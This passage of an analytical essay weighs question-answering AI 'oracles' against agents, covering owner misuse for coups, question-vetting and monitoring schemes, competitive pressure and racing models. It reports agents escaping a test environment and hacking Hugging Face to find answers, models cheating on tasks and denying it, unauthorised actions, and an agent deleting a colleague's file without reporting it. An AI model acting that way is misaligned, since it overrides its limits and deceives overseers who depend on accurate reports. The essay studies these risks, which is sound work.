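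An oracle doesn't replace these officials, but it can help a leader get around them. Officials can most easily refuse an order that is plainly illegal, so an oracle could suggest a series of steps that each look legal or at least debatable. It could also predict which official would object, so the leader could transfer that person beforehand.

An oracle can replace some workers just by answering questions. For example, a secret police force might want to know which of a billion messages criticise the president. It would once have needed thousands of clerks to read them, and some of those clerks might have warned their neighbours. With an oracle, it can ask the same question about each message. Officers still have to make the arrests, but far fewer people know what the police are looking for.

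An owner could also mislead everyone else who relies on the oracle. Davidson and colleagues imagine a scenario in which most of an army uses the same AI for strategic advice. A few officers break into the system and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An oracle's owner wouldn't have to break in, and could mislead people even if the oracle were perfectly honest, by changing its answers before anyone else read them. An army can protect itself by consulting several advisers with different owners.

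People's refusal to cooperate remains a strong check on plans that need many people to do something openly wrong, such as building a secret army or firing on a crowd. It is a much weaker check on plans that need only a few carefully chosen people, or many people who each do something that seems harmless.

### Publishing questions and voting on them

An oracle's own staff might not stop a dangerous owner, but outsiders could try to control what the oracle is asked. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested publishing questions in advance and requiring a supermajority vote before anyone asks them. If approval took two-thirds of a 15-member panel, someone who wanted advice on a coup would need ten accomplices on the panel or would have to make the question sound innocent.

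If the panel voted on one question every ten minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, it could handle 12,000 questions a year. A company that sold answers to the public might receive that many in a minute. The company could send the panel only the questions on sensitive subjects, but somebody would have to sort them, and an owner could divide a sensitive question into several ones that look harmless.

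Publishing the questions would also expose legitimate secrets. If a defence ministry asks how to protect a certain harbour from a surprise attack in June, everyone learns what it is worried about. If a company asks which of its drugs will fail, its competitors and shareholders learn that it asked. A less honest owner could use the need to protect such secrets as a good excuse not to publish. One compromise would be to publish a digital fingerprint of each question immediately and the question itself some years later. The owner then couldn't change the record, although it could still leave a question out.

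An owner that is already far ahead has little to gain from accepting such rules. Potential owners are more likely to accept them early, before anyone knows who will own the first oracle, because each has reason to fear that someone else will. Davidson and colleagues make this argument about leaders in general. They also suggest writing limits into the contracts under which governments buy AI, because neither side can change a contract alone. An owner that needs other people's chips, electricity or investment might agree to rules in exchange.

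Even rules that a determined owner could break might prevent some coups. Davidson and colleagues think that many people would seize power only if they happened to find an easy opportunity. A leader might ask an honest, unrestricted oracle how best to achieve some ordinary political aim, and the oracle might well answer that the best way is to seize power. If the leader has to put the question to a panel first, the opportunity is less likely to arise.

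### Who could detect a secret question?

These rules don't help if the owner can ask questions in secret. One question uses too little electricity and computing time for outsiders to detect, though running thousands of copies for months is easier to notice. The owner's staff could record every question automatically, but senior people could order them to make exceptions. Davidson and colleagues expect chief executives to demand unmonitored access by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks, and heads of state to demand it for national security.

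Reviewing the records later should work better against a power grab than against terrorism. A terrorist may need only one answer, so discovering it a week later is no use. Planning a coup would probably take many questions over weeks or months, and a reviewer might recognise the pattern before the plan was ready. But the reviewer would need complete records and the power to act on them.

Several independent key-holders could control the oracle as well as its filter, but that wouldn't help if somebody had secretly copied the weights. Employees might notice a copy being made or an unexplained use of the data centre, but there may be fewer employees in future because AI is taking over much of the work of developing AI. An owner could also hide what its oracle can do. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies had no legal duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

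Outside testers can also lose their access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time that Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing of a model. Such tests measure only what a model can do, so even testers with access wouldn't learn from them what its owner has been asking it.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed stronger rules. He wanted mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That list doesn't include a company using its own model to gain power. One of his later proposals comes closer to addressing that danger. It would place evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, according to *On Dario's Second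 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators might see the records or hear from worried colleagues. For this to work against a company's owner, they would have to be chosen and paid by someone else.

### Limiting access or limiting the owner

Letting fewer people use an AI system makes misuse by strangers harder, but it gives more power to those who still have access and to whoever chose them.

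Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of this. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that the company had given an early version to about 150 organisations since April. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) attributes this to the model's ability to find security flaws and lists the US government among the users. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has safeguards, to the public but kept Mythos itself restricted.

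This gave defenders time to fix their software before criminals had the same tool. But a private company chose which 150 organisations got that time, and any of those organisations could also have looked for flaws in other people's software. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several parties watch even defensive work like this, to make sure that those doing it report and fix the flaws they find.

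In November 2026 the restrictions went further. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up. During such a pause, the public can't misuse the newest models, but the developer may still be able to use them.

Anthropic also put a limit on itself, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This is unusual because it restricts the owner and not just the public. But the company can drop the rule whenever it likes, and it applies to AI development, not to questions about elections, rivals or the law.

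A delay of a few months matters more if AI is improving quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce as much progress as three recent years did in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. ChatGPT came out about three years after GPT-2, an early model that struggled to write a coherent page. If the public were four months behind then, it might be using something like GPT-2 while the owner used something like ChatGPT.

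The two remedies conflict less if the rules differ by type of answer. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, because it does the most harm when only one group has it. The same is true of forecasts. If everyone can ask the oracle about the contract that costs 50 cents, the price rises to 60 cents and nobody has an advantage. Davidson and colleagues would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect important systems. They would keep weapons design away from the public but have several government bodies oversee it.

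It also helps if someone other than the owner decides who gets access. A regulator or a court could do this, but a government that chose the users might favour its own supporters. Davidson and colleagues therefore want representatives of all major parties to have access to systems too dangerous for the public. This would make a coup harder, but it wouldn't stop a united country from using its oracle against the rest of the world. They suggest that foreign governments should share in strategic advice too. A country that agreed to this would be giving up any hope of a decisive strategic advantage.

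## Whether owners would keep the system to answering questions

Rules about who may question an oracle are of little use if its owner turns it into an agent. The owner can usually do this by adding software, and may have good commercial reasons to.

The independent researcher Gwern gives two reasons owners might not keep a system to answering questions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent is worth more than a tool because it can act without waiting for a slow human. Gwern thinks it will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own actions learns and reasons better.

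### The slow human step

The first argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a part that takes a fraction p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast.

Suppose a laboratory project takes ten days. An AI system spends one day on calculations, and people spend the other nine reading its recommendations, approving them and carrying them out. An oracle that answered instantly would save at most one day, making the laboratory 1.11 times as fast. If an agent did the people's work instantly but still spent a day on its calculations, the project would take one day.

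Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. A rival without a supervisor could win even with a worse program.

People can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where players may consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves.

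But an agent may not be able to eliminate all nine days in the laboratory. If the project spends six of them waiting for cells to grow, the agent has to wait too. Even if it did everything else instantly, the project would take six days, so the laboratory would be about 1.7 times as fast, not ten times.

An oracle can also save people time by telling them what not to try. Suppose that only one project in ten succeeds, so the laboratory needs 100 days for each success. An oracle that could predict which project would work could cut this to nine days, with people still doing all the work. An agent would need ten days without that foresight and one day with it. The agent with foresight would still be faster, but the oracle's owner would already have most of the benefit.

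Owners face the most pressure to remove people from the process when the work consists of a huge number of quick decisions, as in trading or defending a computer network. A government that wants advice on a treaty faces much less pressure, since the negotiations will take months anyway.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only give answers, which makes it perform as well as the tool, and it can do better where acting helps. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only performance, and an agent that could safely keep to answering questions may not do so.

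The more practical part of the argument is that a system that can choose which data to collect can learn far more from each observation than one that can't. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,024 increasing doses. If they test doses at random, they need about 680 tests on average to be certain of the answer, but if they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need only ten, because each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

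Choosing actions also lets a system find situations that its training data don't contain. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional level to well above any human. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no one in those games tried them.

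These examples don't all count against an oracle. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, and developers could let an oracle do the same. Gwern also counts many of a network's internal choices as actions, such as which part of an image to examine and how long to keep calculating. An oracle can make all of those choices, because they affect the world only through its answers. It can also request data, as Karnofsky proposed for his tool. In the drug example, it would name a dose, wait for people to test it, and then name the next. It would need the same ten tests as an agent and would be slower only by the time people took between tests.

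An oracle is at a disadvantage on tasks that can be learned only through a vast number of real-world trials, such as gripping objects with a robot or influencing people. YouTube, for example, once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the system for what its recommendations led to. One of the engineers behind the change called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system could "lead the users toward a different state".

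Consequence-invariant training rules out that kind of reward. Gwern's second argument is therefore a bigger problem for LawZero's kind of oracle than for a boxed agent, which could learn from rewards before its owner confined it. A company that wants to influence its customers would give up something valuable by using a system that had never learned from the effects of its answers.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

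Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an owner might turn a tool into an agent just by following its advice. Suppose the owner asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the money, staff and equipment available. The tool is also an available resource, and it is fast and highly intelligent. A good plan for almost any goal will therefore use the tool, and the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal.

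A plan could give the tool a way to act without this being obvious. It could include software that happens to give the tool control over something, or it could have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations. The tool doesn't need to want this. It only has to score plans by how well they would work, and plans that let it act score highly because they would work.

A commenter objected that a tool can do one limited task and stop. Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan, which could still turn the tool into an agent after the tool has stopped. Another commenter thought that future tools would develop gradually from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents. Armstrong accepted that the argument works in a toy example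 and that finding out how far it extends to the real world would take much longer research.

An owner could tell the oracle to leave itself out of its plans. That would deal with the simplest version of the problem, although somebody would have to define what counts as leaving itself out. The instruction would also have a visible drawback. An oracle could honestly tell a health ministry that an epidemic would kill 40,000 people if officials ran the response and 15,000 if the oracle did. A minister who kept the system confined would then have to defend the additional 25,000 deaths.

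Most owners would probably turn an oracle into an agent gradually. One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". For example, an owner might first let the oracle fetch its own data, then book routine tests, and then order supplies below a certain price. Karnofsky also favoured this gradual approach. It is sensible if the system is honest, but a good record with small orders is only weak evidence that the system would handle large ones well.

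### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence and agency have to go together. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares intelligence with physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. The forklift adds strength without having any goals of its own. In the same way, a language model that has only learned to continue text can provide intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI system.

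Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. He expects people to build agents and doesn't think humans must always remain involved. But he thinks that learning to predict a fixed collection of data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that an agent is a thin layer on top. One reason is that a predictor can learn in a few months from a trillion words that people have already written. A system that had to act and then wait one second for each result would need about 32,000 years to see a trillion results, unless many copies worked at once.

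If Barak is right, an owner doesn't have to build an agent to get a highly intelligent system, which weakens Gwern's second argument. But it also means that anyone who has such a system can easily turn it into an agent. Barak lists three ways to do so: further training on examples, reinforcement learning, and describing an agent in the prompt. He also expects many agents with competing aims to share the same underlying model. He thinks this makes a world with one dominant AI less likely, but he doesn't claim that the alternative would be safer.

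Developers have put much more effort into the layer since he wrote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up prediction, when much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in training to predict. Developers then shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from what it did after the base model had learned to predict. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning.

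This is a problem for the idea that the layer is thin. Developers evidently found reinforcement learning worth paying for, though Ord thinks it is a very inefficient way to use computing power. He estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to match the benefit of giving a model 100 times as much when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data behind such estimates and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

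Reinforcement learning doesn't always train a system to act in the world, though. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), distinguishes training on problems with checkable answers, which teaches a model to reason before it replies, from "agentic training", which teaches it to use software and deal with people. An oracle's developers could use only the first kind. So the shift since 2023 is good evidence that prediction alone isn't enough for the best results, but weaker evidence that the best answers require access to the outside world.

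### RAND's estimate

The economist Tobias Sytsma tries to estimate the benefits of agents in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can make more of these systems by buying more computing hardware.

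Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as how many agents a given amount of hardware could support. Agent World's annual growth was higher than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by only about 0.1 points. In those runs, the agents were inefficient and there was too little hardware to run many of them.

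| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, where an economy without AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs pull up the averages. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate would end up about 1.7 times as large as one without AI, which is a big difference but much less than 3.68 times.

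The table doesn't show what an owner would lose by limiting a superintelligence to answering questions, because it compares weak tools with trustworthy agents. Tool World contains only narrow, specialised systems, which make the economy just 3% larger after 20 years, and Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want. In this debate, the owner would be choosing between a superintelligent oracle and agents that might not be trustworthy.

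The model's research equation gives a rough idea of how much the first assumption matters. If A is the level of technology and R is the effective number of researchers, technology improves at the rate

$$\dot A = \lambda R A^{\phi},$$

where λ is set so that technology initially improves by 0.9% a year, and φ is about 0.45, which makes growth slow down as the easier ideas run out. Sytsma assumes that tools make each researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive.

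If an oracle made each researcher ten times as productive and the number of human researchers stayed constant, technology would reach about 3.5 times its 2025 level by 2045, compared with 1.2 times without the oracle. The economy would be roughly two to three times as large as it would be without the oracle, depending on how quickly investment caught up. That is more than agents achieve in the model's median run, although superintelligent agents would presumably also do better than the modeled ones.

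Amdahl's law also bears on whether an oracle could make researchers ten times as productive. A perfect oracle would make research only 1.1 times as fast if people account for 91% of the time it takes, and 1.9 times as fast if they account for 53%. These are the bottom and top of Sytsma's range. To beat the tools in the model, an oracle would have to save people from most of the experiments that fail, not just answer quickly.

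Sytsma also calculated that a society would prefer tools if their other benefits, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much the society dislikes risk. That is a small amount to give up to avoid a catastrophe that could kill everyone. But a company deciding whether to sell agents doesn't compare its profits with the risk to everyone else. If agents could start to multiply one month earlier, the gain in the same model would be about 5% of a year's GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. Even a small share of that would give a company a strong incentive to hurry.

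### From chatbots to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered questions in a chat window. If users had been satisfied with that, developers would have had less reason to build anything else.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coasean Singularity?* why people want AI systems that do more than answer questions. A system that finds a gas grill, haggles over the price and arranges delivery saves the buyer more work than one that lists prices or gives advice. People may accept somewhat worse decisions in return for much less effort. Agents also make it worth doing things that nobody would have bothered with before, such as asking 50 suppliers for a quote.

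Shahidi and colleagues describe Deep Research as perhaps the prototypical agent. Google introduced the product, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon copied it. A user asks a question, and the system searches the web, decides what to read next and writes a report. The user still gets only an answer, but the developers gave the system internet access and let it choose its own steps so that the answer would be better. A company can therefore start turning a question-answerer into an agent while still selling only answers.

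Turning a question-answering system into an agent doesn't require a new kind of model. A scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools, is enough for a simple agent, though further training makes it more reliable. Brown University teaching slides from 2026 define agents as language models "that can use tools and work indefinitely". Their example tasks include building an operating system's core from source code and setting up a server. On a benchmark of such tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65% and its later Mythos model scored 82%.

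In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Gwern's case looks stronger because the agents could divide up the work, try different approaches and run one another's code without waiting for anyone to approve each step. If a person had spent just one minute approving a single step by each agent, the approvals would have taken about 167 hours, longer than the agents took to find the solution.

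All this activity nevertheless produced a proof, which is an answer, and the agents did not need to act outside the computers they were running on. A company could keep 10,000 agents in a sealed data centre and release only what they wrote. For everyone outside, this system would be an oracle. The owner could get much of the benefit of agents this way, at least for mathematics and software, without giving them access to the world. But the system would have all the dangers of a confined agent, and its safety would depend on the confinement holding.

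Some attempts to confine AI systems have already failed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Their developers had given them the test to solve, and the agents found it easier to break out than to solve it.

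LawZero plans to go beyond an oracle and is already researching agents built on its Predictor. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presented non-agentic AI as the start of a path towards building safe agents. Even the people building the most careful oracle expect to need agents, so they don't seem confident that the world will settle for oracles.

### What misbehaving agents cost

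Agents would be less attractive if they often did things their owners didn't want. Constantin's report *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which five leading models all cheated on hacking tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published in August, describes another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

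Bengio attributes such behaviour to training by trial and error. Developers adjust the model to make rewarded actions more likely, and the finished model behaves as though rewards were still coming. It approximately searches for the actions most likely to succeed. A larger model trained for longer searches better, so it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Bengio therefore expects misbehaviour to become more severe as AI improves, unless developers change how they train it.

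The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated during ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

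OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%. Suppose a buyer pays $50 more per task to have staff carry out an oracle's advice than to use an agent, and that this prevents all cheating. The agent is still cheaper if the average incident of cheating costs the buyer less than $50 divided by the cheating rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cost per incident above which the oracle is cheaper |
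|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $6,250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $1,220 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $625 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $269 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $80 |

The rates come from Gray Swan and InternetUA. They are based on 25 test scenarios, and the rate in a real office could be quite different. The $50 is invented. But the table suggests that for a buyer who worries about cheating, buying a better agent is an easier remedy than giving up agents. Switching from the worst model to the best cuts the rate by almost 99%.

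There is less information about how much harm an incident causes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier judged that 40.7% involved no real damage, 38.1% a minor, recoverable loss, 17.1% real harm, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that worked. The reports suggest that most incidents do little harm and a few do a lot, which makes the average hard to estimate and easy for a buyer to ignore.

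Low cheating rates also don't address Bengio's worry, which is about severity. A model that cheats in one run out of 125 could still be more dangerous than one that cheats more often, if it does far more damage when it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so its low rate is encouraging evidence that greater ability needn't mean more frequent cheating. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent agent would do in the rare cases when it cheated.

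### Could buyers come to prefer oracles?

Some buyers may be content with answers. A mathematician wants a proof, and a judge who uses AI to summarise the evidence still has to give the verdict in person. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The worry that many copies of one agent would all fail at once could do the same. If a hospital had to pay whenever its agent harmed a patient, it might decide that paying for a doctor's time would be cheaper.

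Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, know what they want and act faithfully on their behalf. But they don't expect buyers to insist on perfection, just as people don't insist on perfect estate agents. Buyers will want to know when an agent is likely to fail and who is to blame if it does. A developer can meet these demands by building better agents, without going back to systems that only answer questions.

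Buyers could also keep their agents and have a system like Scientist AI check them. Bengio promoted this use again in a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. If 10,000 agents each did one task, 80 of them cheated, and a monitor caught 90% of the cheating while wrongly stopping 5% of the honest work, it would stop 72 cheats and 496 honest agents. People would then have to look at 568 tasks instead of 10,000.

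In the laboratory from the first example, those 568 projects would take the full ten days and the rest would take one. The average would be about a day and a half, so the laboratory would still be more than six times as fast as with an oracle that needed people for everything. Eight cheats would also go undetected. An owner who could tolerate that would have little reason to return to an oracle, and giving the agents more to do would seem safer as the monitor improved.

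Monitoring agents is a valuable use for an honest question-answering system, but its purpose is to make agents acceptable. LawZero's oracle could therefore succeed commercially and still increase the number of agents in the world.

Agents' misbehaviour would push buyers towards oracles more strongly if buyers had to pay for all the damage. Another company was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. When an agent harms outsiders, its user may lose nothing and may even get the task done sooner. Courts could change this by making users or developers pay, but they can't collect more than a company owns, and a superintelligent agent could do far more damage than that.

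An owner might still limit its most powerful system to answering questions, because an agent that the owner can't control is dangerous to the owner too. This reason for restraint gets stronger as the system becomes more capable, but the gains from speed also grow. An owner that is unsure whether its agents are safe may take the risk if it is losing customers to a competitor that already has, unless its competitors have agreed to the same limits.

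## Whether rivalry makes owners cut safeguards

An owner that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip precautions that take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much safety competing teams would give up and what would make them give up more.

### The racing model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

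The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When µ is 10, it gains only a tenth as much as it would from that rise in capability.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

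Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But if it was going to win anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

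$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Both would do better by agreeing on complete safety, because each would still win half the time and no win would end in disaster. But either team could gain by breaking the agreement. If one cut its safety to 0.8 while the other kept the agreement, it would win 68% of the time, and its average payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54.

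### Knowledge, enmity and the number of teams

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The safety level becomes

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

again with a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose e = 1 and the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader can set its safety level at 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5, and the other team can't beat that even with no precautions. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The other team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its payoff would then be just under 0.3, whereas it can get 0.3 by letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety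 level is its lead divided by e, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk of disaster. So do more teams, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking large risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

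Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is always safest when nobody knows who is ahead. But they noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it makes public debate about the risks harder.

People seem to behave a little like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. Playing a game is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that a cautious owner may become less cautious after falling behind.

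Whether rivals cut safeguards depends a lot on how bad it is to come second. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases risks for the racer too, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In the 2013 model, two teams choose complete safety if neither knows who is ahead and both would mind losing only half as much as a disaster.

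### When the prize is an oracle

The model ends when somebody builds the AI, but three of the main safeguards on an oracle apply only after that: vetting users, checking answers and limiting what people may ask. Owners can therefore keep competing by cutting these safeguards after they have all built an oracle.

An owner that vets users loses customers, since some people won't wait for approval if a rival will serve them today. Checking answers takes time, and the answers most worth checking, such as a design for a new drug, can take years to check. Limits on questions turn away people who want to ask the restricted ones. An owner may be able to accept these losses and delays when serving the public, but it will find it harder to limit its own staff, who can ask the oracle how to build a better oracle. Those answers help the owner most in the race, so it has the strongest reason to exempt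 them from a slow review.

In the 2013 model, disaster also depends only on the winner's precautions, whereas with misuse one careless owner is enough to cause it, however careful the others are. If five owners each have a 95% chance of preventing a catastrophic misuse of their oracle, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%.

Models of AI races also differ in who suffers from a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that it ruins everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the team that skipped the precautions bears the risk. If an oracle is misused, most of the harm could fall on strangers while the owner keeps its business.

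It is easy to add this to the 2013 model. Let d be the winner's payoff after a disaster, while the loser still gets nothing. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and nobody's capability known, the safety level becomes

$$s = \frac{1-3d}{2(1-d)}.$$

When d is 0, safety is the original 50%. If the winner keeps a fifth of the value of success (d = 0.2), safety falls to 25%. If it keeps a third, the teams take no precautions.

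If the disaster is that the owner seizes power, the owner may value that outcome as much as success. If so, the owner has no reason to keep safeguards that restrain it, with or without a rival. Rivalry still gives the owner an excuse to remove those safeguards, and it makes everyone else more afraid of coming second, which means a higher e in the model.

### Do customers and courts reward safety?

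The racing model leaves out anyone who might reward safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but describes an opposing "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

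He is describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce. The mechanism works best for practices that outsiders can see. Customers will notice if an oracle gives them wrong answers, so they have a reason to pay for checking. They gain much less when the owner vets other customers, and limits on questions may annoy them. They probably won't know whether the owner reviews the questions its own staff ask.

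Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to get its rivals to raise their safety standards, but that by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field.

Courts could make owners pay for harm to strangers, which would lower d. If a disaster left the winner with a payoff of −0.5, worse than losing the race, the formula gives a safety level of 83%, and at −1 it gives complete safety. But a company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has little more to lose from bankruptcy after a disaster.

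### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The model would predict this, because a company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up or get further ahead.

In November, however, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

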